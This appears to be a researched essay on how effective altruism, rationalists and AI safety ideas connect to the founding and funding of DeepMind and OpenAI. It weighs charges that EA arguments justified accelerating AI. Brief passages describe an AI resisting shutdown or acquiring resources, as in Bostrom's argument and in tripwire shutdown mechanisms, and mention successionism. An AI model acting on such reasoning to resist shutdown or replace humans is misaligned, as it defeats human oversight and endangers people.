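# Effective altruism and AI safety, and whether effective altruist arguments have been used to justify accelerating dangerous AI

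## Effective altruism, AI safety and what is being claimed

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and set of ideas about using evidence and reason to do the most good with a given amount of money and time. In autumn 2026, Trump administration officials accused it of holding American AI back in the race with China, a charge that Scribner (2026) set out in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. In the same weeks, other critics accused EA of having helped to build AI. Torres (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that "Anthropic is basically an EA organization", referring to the company that makes the Claude models.

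Both charges can be true at once, because a movement with many thousands of adherents and several large funders can pay for campaigns to regulate AI and also supply AI companies with staff and money. Whether either is true depends on who counts as part of the movement and what exactly its critics think it did.

### The movement and its organisations

According to Levov's *Getting Good* (2026), most effective altruists trace their ideas to a 1972 essay by the philosopher Peter Singer. Singer argued that someone who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if their clothes get muddy. He argued that people in rich countries are in much the same position towards people dying of hunger abroad, and so owe them far more than they give.

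EA added the question of which rescue to attempt when many are possible, which the pond example leaves out. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, lists what adherents ask of any cause: how many people it helps, whether anyone else is working on it, whether the work would happen anyway, and whether it holds up when tested. Their shorthand for a good cause is "important, neglected, and tractable". Malaria nets easily meet these criteria, and many adherents thought the risks of advanced AI did too, at a time when hardly anyone worked on them.

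GiveWell, the oldest of the main organisations, estimates how much good charities do per dollar. Huxiu's *起底Anthropic前史* (2026), a Chinese article hostile to everyone in it, says that Holden Karnofsky ran a charity club with Elie Hassenfeld among colleagues at the hedge fund Bridgewater, then left to start GiveWell in 2007. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities (Nolan and Forlini, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, 2026). 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers and is named after the number of hours in an average working life, followed in 2011 (Quillette, *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way*, 2023). In February 2012 Ord, MacAskill, Nick Beckstead and Michelle Hutchinson launched the Centre for Effective Altruism as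 an umbrella organisation for Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch* treats that launch as the moment when a philosophy became a social movement.

According to Huxiu, GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, set up the forerunner of Open Philanthropy in 2011. Open Philanthropy became the largest EA-linked funder and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

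None of these bodies runs EA. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) explains that EA has no leader or spokesperson and that the Centre for Effective Altruism supports the movement without directing it. EA also has no membership roll. Giving What We Can knows who has signed its pledge, but many people attend the conferences or work at EA organisations without signing anything. The movement's size can therefore be given only roughly, and Singer, in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026), refers to "tens of thousands of people all over the world".

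This matters because much of the argument is about who belongs to the movement. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) quotes Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, who is married to Karnofsky, as saying of effective altruism, "I don't identify with that terminology". Accepting all such denials would exclude some of the movement's best-connected people, but ignoring them would let critics count anyone they like as a member. The term "EA-linked" avoids this choice because it applies to any person or body with documented funding, staff or membership ties to EA organisations, whether or not they accept the label.

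The quality of the documents also matters. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) set out to show that the two leaders of Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit that supported an open letter for slowing AI, came out of EA. Wang found solid evidence for Page Hedley: an EA Forum account dating to 2015, a talk at the EA Global conference in 2016 and a directorship at Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaker with close EA ties. Wang's evidence for Steven Adler is a job at an institute whose founder Wang calls an effective altruist, and a donation to a political committee that got most of its money from Anthropic through an intermediary. This shows little more than that Adler and Anthropic backed the same politics.

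### Rationalists, longtermists and AI safety researchers

Critics and journalists often use "EA" for a wider group than effective altruists themselves. The community closest to EA is the rationalists, which formed around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the blog LessWrong with the aim of reasoning better. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace it to an older transhumanist scene and to the institute that Yudkowsky founded in 2000, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Rationalists were therefore preoccupied with superintelligent AI before EA existed, while EA began with charity and came to AI later. From the early 2010s, many people belonged to both communities, which shared a taste for settling moral questions with numbers.

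Some writers deliberately drop the distinction. Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, relabels the rationalist community "the EA formation". Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined a broader label in 2023, TESCREAL, which Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, spells out as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Such labels have some use for tracing where ideas came from, since the groups do overlap, but they are close to useless for assigning responsibility. A schoolteacher who gives a tenth of her salary to buy malaria nets and has never opened LessWrong is an effective altruist by any definition, but she had no part in what Yudkowsky's circle did.

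Longtermism, which grew out of EA, is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. It gives special weight to existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying most of humanity's potential. Many effective altruists reject longtermism or work on other things. Worry about AI doesn't depend on longtermism either, since someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone within twenty years has enough reason to act for the sake of people already alive.

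AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm. Campos and Schiff describe AI ethics as a separate field that concentrates on bias, transparency and power, though the two share some concerns. EA funded and staffed much of the early work on AI safety, and the two communities still overlap a great deal, but they have been growing more separate. Olvera observes that many newcomers to AI safety join because they care about AI, not because of EA. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, a memo for one of the movement's coordination meetings, reports that some people already regard EA as a legacy movement about to fade away. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told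 AFP that it would be "false to say EA is AI safety", and pointed out that global health has long received much more of the money.

### Three ideas behind the arguments

The expected value of an action is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. Suppose a donor has $50,000. One programme will certainly save 10 lives with it. Another has a 1% chance of saving 2,000 lives and otherwise achieves nothing, so its expected value is 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 lives, twice that of the first. If the true chance is 0.4%, its expected value is only 8 lives and the first programme is better. Existential risks involve higher stakes and smaller probabilities. A project that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in ten million has an expected value of 800 lives, counting only the eight billion or so people now living. Nobody can measure a change in risk that small,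 and if the project in fact raises the chance by the same amount, its expected value is minus 800 lives. Much of the dispute over EA and AI is about whether such projects lower the risk or raise it.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if someone acts and what would have happened if they had not. The question on Olvera's list about whether the work would happen anyway is meant to test this. If a donor buys nets that a government was about to buy, the children sleep under nets either way, and the donor has in effect paid for whatever the government does with the money it kept. Similarly, an investor who puts $100 million into an AI company that would have found the same sum elsewhere a month later has sped the company up by roughly a month, which is a much smaller effect than causing everything the company went on to do.

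Replaceability is the claim that doing a job or building a technology changes little because someone else would do it anyway. Suppose an engineer is offered a job at an AI company, and the runner-up would be 95% as productive. By accepting, the engineer adds only 5% of their own output to what the company would have had anyway. If the engineer is also more worried about safety than the runner-up, taking the job seems to do little harm and some good. This is a common argument for working inside AI companies, and it depends on the engineer being easy to replace as an engineer but hard to replace as a voice for caution. Both can be true of one person, but each needs its own evidence. The replaceability claim also does not account for the scarcity of skilled people. If the runner-up leaves another AI laboratory to fill the post, that laboratory has to hire as well, and a hundred refusals might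 slow a company even if one would not.

### Why safety work can speed AI up

Capabilities work is work that makes AI systems more powerful. Frontier AI companies, which train models that are among the most capable of their time, do both capabilities work and safety work, and one piece of research can be both.

The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers show people two answers from a model and ask which is better. They use many such choices to train a second model to predict what people prefer, then adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. People worried about AI safety did much of the early work on this method because it offered a way to train a system toward a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. It also turned models that only continued text into assistants that follow instructions. Companies sell these assistants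 and use the revenue to build larger models. Research on reliability has a similar double effect, since a bank or hospital that would reject an erratic system may buy a dependable one.

Acceleration means bringing powerful AI about sooner than it would otherwise have come, whether or not anyone intends it. Safety research can contribute to it, so the label on a project or grant does not determine its effect. One structural problem of the whole field, according to Campos and Schiff, is that some of the people trying to make AI safe work inside the companies that are making it more capable.

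### Five claims

People who blame EA for dangerous AI may mean that its members build AI, that its money funded AI development, that its warnings got the builders interested in AI, that people who hold its principles argue for building AI, or that outsiders use its language to justify what they already wanted to do. Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false.

The claim that members of the movement build AI is the easiest to check. Nolan and Forlini report that many adherents have gravitated towards OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, drawn particularly by AI safety. Good evidence would match company staff against pledges, earlier jobs at EA organisations and people's own statements, and would record what each person did at the company. Their roles matter because studying how a model works internally and training the next, larger one are both work at an AI company,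 but have very different implications for the charge.

The evidence for the claim about money is grant and investment records with dates, terms and amounts. The best-known entry is the $30 million that Open Philanthropy reportedly gave OpenAI in 2017, which Scribner mentions. That figure means little unless one compares it with what OpenAI raised from everyone else and asks whether other funders would have provided the money instead.

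Gebru (2022) made an early version of the charge that warnings about AI encourage people to build it, writing in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* that the movement's ideology was "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems, ironically in the name of 'AI safety'". On this view, ambitious people who hear that a machine could take over the world may conclude that it is worth owning. Good evidence for this would be founders' letters or emails from the time, showing that they met the warnings before they decided to build and that the warnings changed their minds. Personal contact is weaker evidence. Campos and Schiff relate that Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, who became its first investor. But the founders already wanted to build general AI, and DeepMind dates from 2010, the year before a group of Oxford academics coined the term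 "effective altruism".

The remaining two claims are about arguments. An EA-style argument justifies an act by its expected good for everyone, impartially counted, compared with what would happen otherwise. When someone who holds the underlying principles and acts on them elsewhere offers such an argument for building AI, that is sincere use. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, has something like this in mind in calling the movement too open to handing the future to AI. Dan Hendrycks goes further in *Suicidal Compassion*, an essay in the same magazine, and warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a cosmos full of blissful AIs. (The view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity is called successionism.)

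Showing that someone sincerely used an effective altruist (EA) argument requires the argument in their own words, from around the time of the decision, and evidence of a personal sacrifice. According to Huxiu, Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, gave $10,000 through GiveWell to African health charities in 2009, when he was a doctoral student. The gift is better evidence of his principles than any later interview about whether he calls himself an effective altruist, but it doesn't show why he founded a company twelve years later. A resemblance to EA arguments is also not enough, because economists and civil servants weigh costs and benefits for everyone too, and most of them did not learn to do so from EA.

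Borrowed use means that someone with no evident commitment to EA's principles uses its language or reasoning. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) accuses the Silicon Valley elite of this, claiming that they took up the movement because it justified the oligarchy they already wanted. The best evidence for the accusation would be private statements that contradict the public ones. Weaker evidence would be that someone uses an argument only when it suits them and drops it when it would cost them money. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), which wants technology, and above all AI, to be developed as fast as possible, is an odd case because its founders took EA's name in parody and never pretended to share its principles.

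Sam Bankman-Fried is harder to classify. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave lavishly to EA causes and went to prison for fraud. *Qu’est-ce que l’altruisme efficace ?* (2026), an interview with Antonin Broi, opens by describing EA as the veil of virtue behind which he hid his crimes, which would mean he used its arguments without believing them. But Torres dates Bankman-Fried's first lunch with MacAskill to 2012, seven years before FTX existed, so he may well have both believed the arguments and used them as cover.

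## 2000 to 2014: how concern about superintelligence entered effective altruism

### The Singularity Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then aged 20, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. The institute went on to do more than any other organisation to spread worry about superintelligence, but it began as an attempt to build a superintelligence. Its successor, MIRI, gives the original goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". The founders called the arrival of such an intelligence the Singularity.

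Yudkowsky (2000) had explained the hurry a few months earlier in *The Plan to Singularity*. He proposed a "seed AI", a program that would start out less intelligent than a human but repeatedly redesign itself, using each gain in intelligence to make the next, until it overtook everyone. He wanted it finished by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He thought nanotechnology was the invention most likely to wipe out humanity and that only a superintelligence could reliably prevent this, so superintelligence had to come first. He also hoped to win over rich people in Silicon Valley, and wrote that his allies should be ready to fight or evade regulation of AI. In a mailing-list message the next year, Yudkowsky (2001) said he also wanted to stop the 150,000 deaths that occur around the world every day.

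EA did not exist yet, but both are EA-style arguments for acceleration. One is that a dangerous technology is safer if it arrives before a worse one, and the other is that each day of delay means the deaths of people the technology would have saved.

Yudkowsky changed his mind in stages. By January 2001 he accepted that a superintelligence might need extra work to make it friendly, though he had also moved his forecast of its arrival from 2025 to 2008. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), he tried to design that friendliness in. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) dates the main change to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and realised what they would have done if they had worked. He had known there was a risk and had argued carefully for tolerating it. He now thought the quality of those arguments did not matter, because a mistake would kill everyone however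 well he had reasoned.

People also told him that if he stopped to work on safety, less careful projects would build powerful AI first. He admitted that he used to make the same argument, but he now answered that being the best available project does not help if the best is still not good enough. In the comments, a reader whom others addressed as Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, objected that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who did things in that order would probably lose the race. Another reader replied that there is no point in finishing sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome.

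The Institute still wanted to build advanced AI, though it had come to oppose rushing. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that the Institute's stated mission on tax forms until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It also records that in 2008 the Institute gave a grant to start OpenCog, an open-source project to build general AI. Ben Goertzel, then the Institute's director of research, led the project. The Institute played it down after 2009. MIRI now holds that the only reasonable course is to stop AI development altogether until someone has worked out how to make it safe.

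### Bostrom's arithmetic

The philosophical case came from Oxford, where Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005. Several people central to early EA worked there, including Toby Ord and Nick Beckstead, and it later shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The institute's best-known argument comes from a paper Bostrom published two years before founding it, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), in which he asked what humanity loses by being slow to develop advanced technology and settle space.

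He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. He also assumes that an advanced civilisation could use each star's resources to run 10⁴² computer operations per second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations per second. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives 10³⁸ simulated people alive at once. If each lives for about a century, every century of delay means losing 10³⁸ lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so this is roughly 10²⁹ lives per second. For readers who doubt that simulations count, he gives a more cautious estimate of ten billion biological humans around each star, which still means losing more than ten trillion lives per second.

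Bostrom thinks preventing extinction matters more than settling space sooner, because delay would lose only a small part of the future that extinction would lose entirely. He grants that his reasoning seems to be an argument for "the greatest possible urgency", since it implies that settling space one second sooner would do more good than every charity in history.

Suppose the usable future lasts a billion years and humanity has an 80% chance of reaching it. The expected future is 0.8 × 1 billion = 800 million years. A slower, safer course that raises the chance to 81% is just as good even if it starts about 12 million years late, since 0.81 × 988 million is also about 800 million. A one-year delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by one part in a billion. Bostrom himself estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

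Bostrom's number of lives per second doesn't affect the result of this calculation, because it multiplies the losses from delay and from extinction equally. Someone who thinks he overestimated it a trillionfold gets the same answer. The result does depend on how long the future is and who counts in it. The table shows this by changing one assumption at a time while keeping the 80% chance of success.

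| Whose good counts | Cut in extinction risk needed to justify one year's delay |
|---|---|
| Everyone who could live in the next billion years, equally | 0.00000008 percentage points |
| The same people, with future good discounted by 1% a year | 0.8 percentage points |
| Only the six billion people alive in 2003, if superintelligence would save those still living when it came | 0.7 percentage points |

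The last row follows a view that Bostrom considers at the end of his paper. On a "person-affecting" view, morality is about helping people who exist or will exist anyway, and failing to create happy people wrongs nobody. He points out that this view favours haste only if one also believes that some people now alive could survive to enjoy enormously long and rich lives. If nobody now alive will live to see the settlement of space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of six billion people. That loss is in the same range as those from poverty and disease, so donors should give wherever they can help most. Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance of the breakthroughs needed for such long lives below 1%. A person-affecting utilitarian who agrees has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people die of old age before the breakthroughs arrive.

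Yudkowsky's 150,000 deaths a day come to about 55 million a year, or 0.9% of six billion people. If superintelligence would end those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean that 0.9% of the people it could have saved die first, and a cut in risk of about 0.7 percentage points would make up for that loss. This is about nine million times the cut required in the first row. Someone who thinks a year of safety research would lower the risk by half a percentage point should therefore accept the delay only if they count future people.

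Discounting the future has nearly the same effect. Bostrom reasonably argued that the waste would still be enormous under some discounting, but his ranking of safety over speed is much more fragile because it relies on benefits hundreds of millions of years away.

A third way to argue for haste is to accept his ethics but dispute his assumption that going slower makes success more likely. Suppose each year of waiting carries a 0.5% risk of a nanotechnological war that a superintelligence would have prevented, and a year of safety research reduces the risk from AI by only 0.3 percentage points. Then following his own maxim, "Minimize existential risk!", means going faster. Yudkowsky held this position in 2000. It is also the hardest of the three to rule out by philosophy, because it depends on estimates of risk that nobody knows how to make well.

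Readers interested in charity mostly took up the part about safety. In a blog post also called *Astronomical Waste*, Peter (2007) praised the paper for showing that philanthropy should go mainly to preventing extinction. The title's meaning changed in later EA writing. According to the EA Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*, people who use the phrase to support longtermism usually mean the loss from extinction, which Bostrom contrasted with the waste from delay. The person-affecting case for speed got little attention until writers revived it in 2025 and 2026.

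### Karnofsky's 2012 critique

Bostrom's paper gave donors a cause but did not name an organization to fund. For AI, the obvious candidate was the Singularity Institute, and supporters repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate it. In a 2010 post on GiveWell's blog, Holden Karnofsky wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. He did not think the Institute was a strong opportunity for donors, but he planned to attend its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to learn more.

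Karnofsky spent much of the next two years arguing with the Institute's supporters. When Karnofsky (2011) interviewed its staff, they described projects including a panel of experts to sort out the academic literature on topics such as diet. In May and June 2011 he corresponded with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the Institute, about whether anyone could do useful safety research so early (Tallinn and Karnofsky 2011). Tallinn suggested "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it began to misbehave, but Karnofsky doubted that such work could help so far in advance. Timelines lists Dario Amodei, later of Anthropic, as present on their first call.

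In May 2012, Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute, which wanted to work out a mathematical theory of "Friendliness" and build it into an AI that would then reshape the world. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90% even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the theory and found no flaw. He argued that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes.

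Karnofsky's most original objection was that the Institute had simply assumed that advanced AI would be an agent rather than a tool. He called Google Maps a tool because it works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent would make the same calculation and then carry out the result itself. He expected very advanced AI to work as a tool by default, as almost all software did, and thought that such a tool could help people design safe agents later. He also thought it more than 90% likely that the Institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

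Karnofsky concluded that the Institute's work would much more likely have no effect on the risk of human extinction, but that if it did have an effect, it would raise the risk. So one of the earliest charges that AI safety work makes AI more dangerous came from a founder of GiveWell. He feared that the Institute would steer builders towards a more dangerous design, whereas the later charge was about commercial acceleration.

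Karnofsky was partly right about the order of events. Companies first sold chatbots, which are close to his idea of a tool, but then gave the same models the power to act because agents are more useful. He had considered that people might build agents to outrace their rivals, and replied that anyone so reckless would be unlikely to apply a theory of Friendliness. That may be true, but it undermines his hope that tools would remain the normal form of AI.

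Karnofsky also questioned the Institute's competence. He noted that it had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, against a budget of $541,080, and that its staff and supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational, though they had achieved little that would show it. He rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation when the stakes were so high. He regarded this as a form of "Pascal's Mugging", in which someone extracts money by promising a reward so vast that its improbability seems not to matter. It is easy to argue this way from figures like 10²⁹ lives per second, but Karnofsky observed that Yudkowsky and other prominent people at the Institute rejected the argument too.

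Karnofsky still considered reducing extinction risks a fairly promising area for philanthropy, and he advised interested donors to set money aside until better organisations appeared. Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's new director, replied under Karnofsky's post that the objections were generally either correct or ones the Institute had failed to answer clearly in writing. The Institute sold the Summit at the end of 2012, renamed itself MIRI in January 2013 and concentrated on mathematical research. In a January 2014 discussion with Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky, Karnofsky was interested in global catastrophes generally but wary of drawing a sharp line around those that threaten extinction (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014, *Conversation on existential risk*).

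### DeepMind's first investors

By then the same circles had helped to start DeepMind, a company that was trying to build general AI. Its founders were Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. The investor Peter Thiel had begun matching donations to the Singularity Institute in late 2005 and joined its board of advisers in 2006. According to Millicosm's review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of the company, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who put the founders in touch with Thiel. At a party at Thiel's house, Hassabis got Thiel's attention by talking about the balance between bishop and knight in chess. Business Insider quotes Hassabis as saying that he had prepared for the meeting for a year.

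Thiel's Founders Fund paid $2.3 million for nearly half of DeepMind in December 2010, according to Blockworks. Tallinn also invested, though critics often exaggerate his part. In a comment on the LessWrong post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he explained that he missed the first round and that his fund joined the next two, ending up with about 1%. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for a reported $600 million. Pulse estimates that Thiel's fund would have received about $164 million at that price.

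In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), who lead the Institute, list the introduction to Thiel among the effects of their work that they now regard "with ambivalence or regret". The introduction probably mattered a good deal. A prominent AI researcher had told Hassabis that his plan for solving intelligence was nonsense, and the founders sold nearly half of their company for $2.3 million, so they probably had no better offer. But Hassabis had spent a year preparing to meet Thiel and would presumably have looked for another way to reach him.

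The evidence that the *warnings* advertised superintelligence is weaker. Legg had read Yudkowsky's warning by 2008 and argued against the part about waiting. Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd", according to Mallaby, quoted in a LessWrong review of *The Infinity Machine*. Thiel liked DeepMind partly because hardly anyone else did, and by late 2012 he had stopped investing because it had become too expensive and too mainstream, reasons unrelated to fear of superintelligence. Karnofsky, who had heard Thiel speak at the Summits, had the impression that he wanted innovation in general to go faster and did not share the Institute's views on AI. Thiel's later opinions are consistent with this. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* reports a 2025 lecture in which he described the modern Antichrist as a Luddite who wants to stop science, "someone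 like Greta or Eliezer".

Besides warning of the danger, speakers at the Summit told rich technologists that machines might soon surpass humans, an idea most scientists then thought was silly. A listener could accept that forecast and ignore the danger. Yudkowsky had planned to recruit such people in 2000, when he still wanted to develop AI as fast as possible, and the network outlasted that plan. Stronger evidence for the advertising claim comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who later credited Yudkowsky with having "got many of us interested in AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Yudkowsky and Soares quote this remark against themselves, but it does not show whether the danger or the promise interested Altman.

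The safety debate influenced how DeepMind's founders justified their work. The LessWrong review quotes Mallaby's account of how Hassabis imagined gathering the best scientists in a secluded centre to create a safe superintelligence, on the assumption that a single project would be safer than many. Only someone who takes the danger seriously would see this as a reason to build superintelligence, and to build it first.

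### *Superintelligence* and Karnofsky's change of mind

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in the summer of 2014, brought the subject to a much larger audience. He argued that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reason to acquire resources and prevent people from switching it off. He concluded that humanity had to learn to control such a machine before anyone built it. He wanted societies to hold back dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, a policy he called differential technological development. He also repeated, in a separate section, that the person-affecting view favours faster development.

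Elon Musk recommended the book that August and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Many AI researchers were unimpressed. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objected that Bostrom assumed too readily that great intelligence would bring near-omnipotence, and that he exaggerated the difficulty of making a machine behave ethically. But a book by an Oxford philosopher, published by a university press, was harder to dismiss than posts on a mailing list, and people in EA could now give sceptical donors and scientists a version of the argument they might read.

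Karnofsky took longer to be persuaded. In September 2016 he published *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, and one of those issues was the risk from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy, which he then led, had already made AI a priority. That year it gave MIRI $500,000, though its staff still had strong reservations about MIRI's research.

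## 2015 to 2020: OpenAI and the strategy of gaining influence from inside

### The founders' case

In 2015 Sam Altman, who was then running the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought a machine was more likely to wipe people out in pursuit of some other goal than out of malice, and he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He called for regulation in the second part, which the forum post *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2* reproduces.

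In an email of 25 May 2015, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Elon Musk that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" under a nonprofit and promised to support all regulation. In June he added that "safety should be a first-class requirement" and suggested five people to govern the project: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for Open Philanthropy's grants. Field reports in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* that in October Altman proposed a Safety Board to act as a "second key" before the release of anything dangerous.

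In his argument, Altman treats the arrival of AI as settled and addresses only who should build it first. But someone who thinks AI is inevitable can still much prefer that it arrive in 2045 rather than 2030. A new, well-funded laboratory might bring the date forward, both through its own research and by giving Google a rival to outrun. The founders did not consider that risk in their 2015 emails.

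On 11 December 2015 OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit that would put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest", with $1 billion in commitments from Musk, Altman, Peter Thiel and others. The founders wanted AI to be spread as broadly "as is possible safely". Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) copied that wording the same day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it the next day, but the text on OpenAI's website today lacks the word "safely".

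Altman argued that AI should be spread widely because many AIs could work together to stop the occasional bad actor, while nothing could counteract a single AI far stronger than the rest. Scott Alexander objected within a week in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a Slate Star Codex essay that the Future of Life Institute reposted. In his parable, the world's elites make sure that no country can monopolise atomic weapons by sending every household instructions for building a bomb. He also complained that both sides talked about "using" a superintelligence as if it were a microwave.

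Someone sent Musk the essay on 2 January 2016, and Musk forwarded it to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". The founders had privately accepted much of Alexander's objection within three weeks of the launch. This weakens the charge that they later betrayed a principle of openness, but it also means they told the public a simpler story than the one they believed.

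OpenAI and DeepMind were competing for staff from the day OpenAI was announced. Altman heard that day that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI, and he asked Musk whether he could raise all salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk wrote that without the best people in the world "we will get whipped by Deepmind", and that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He feared that DeepMind would give one person or firm control of the future, and this led him to demand more urgency.

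### How far Altman and Musk used the movement's ideas

Altman did not mention effective altruism in the first blog post or in his 2015 emails to Musk. He took the subject of extinction from Bostrom, and his May email resembles an EA argument because it compares building AI with what would happen otherwise and appeals to the good of the world. Nothing in these records shows him giving money or choosing work by the movement's principles elsewhere, so this counts as borrowed use. There is still some evidence that his fear was sincere, because he gave Musk the same argument in private that he and OpenAI gave the public.

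By September 2017, when they were negotiating over who would run a for-profit version of OpenAI, Altman's colleagues were less sure of his motives. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, told him that his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals.

There is better evidence that Musk used the argument sincerely in 2015. In a November email he called AI potentially "the biggest near-term existential threat" and concluded that "action should follow belief". GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) records that he had already given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on the risks, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million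 a year.

Musk had helped to found OpenAI so that no single person would control AI, but in 2017 he insisted that he would "unequivocally have initial control" of the for-profit company, though he added that this would change quickly. Brockman and Sutskever answered that OpenAI existed to avoid an AI dictatorship, and that he was asking for a structure in which he could become the dictator. Musk dropped his argument against one person controlling AI when it would have limited his own power, so he was using it in the borrowed sense, at least from then on.

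The quotation that most clearly ties Musk to EA dates from 2 August 2022, when he recommended *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill's book on longtermism, and wrote "This is a close match for my philosophy", as Daily Times' *Why Elon Musk recommends book What We Owe the Future* reports. The Conversation's *Effective altruism has caught on with billionaire donors* took this as praise for MacAskill's effective altruism in general and tried to judge Musk by it. But Musk was recommending one book, four years after he left OpenAI's board, and the remark cannot explain why he helped to start the company.

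### The $30 million grant

OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy offered general support. In March 2017 it published its reasons for recommending $30 million, at $10 million a year for three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to press for alignment research (work on making AI do what its makers intend), study of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

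The grant was much larger than any Open Philanthropy had made to other groups working on AI risk. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, not from the work the money paid for. It wanted to get close to an organisation that was explicitly trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. These criteria ruled out organisations that worked only on safety. Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. It expected that OpenAI would probably have "far more influence over how things play out" than groups devoted only to reducing risk if transformative AI arrived within about twenty years.

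Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. In the same write-up, Open Philanthropy said it had singled out OpenAI and DeepMind largely because of its technical advisers' views. It did not name those advisers, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI's own employees vouched for OpenAI. Most informed people in 2017 would have put both laboratories near the top. But the ties gave Karnofsky, who was about to become one of OpenAI's overseers, personal reasons to think well of it.

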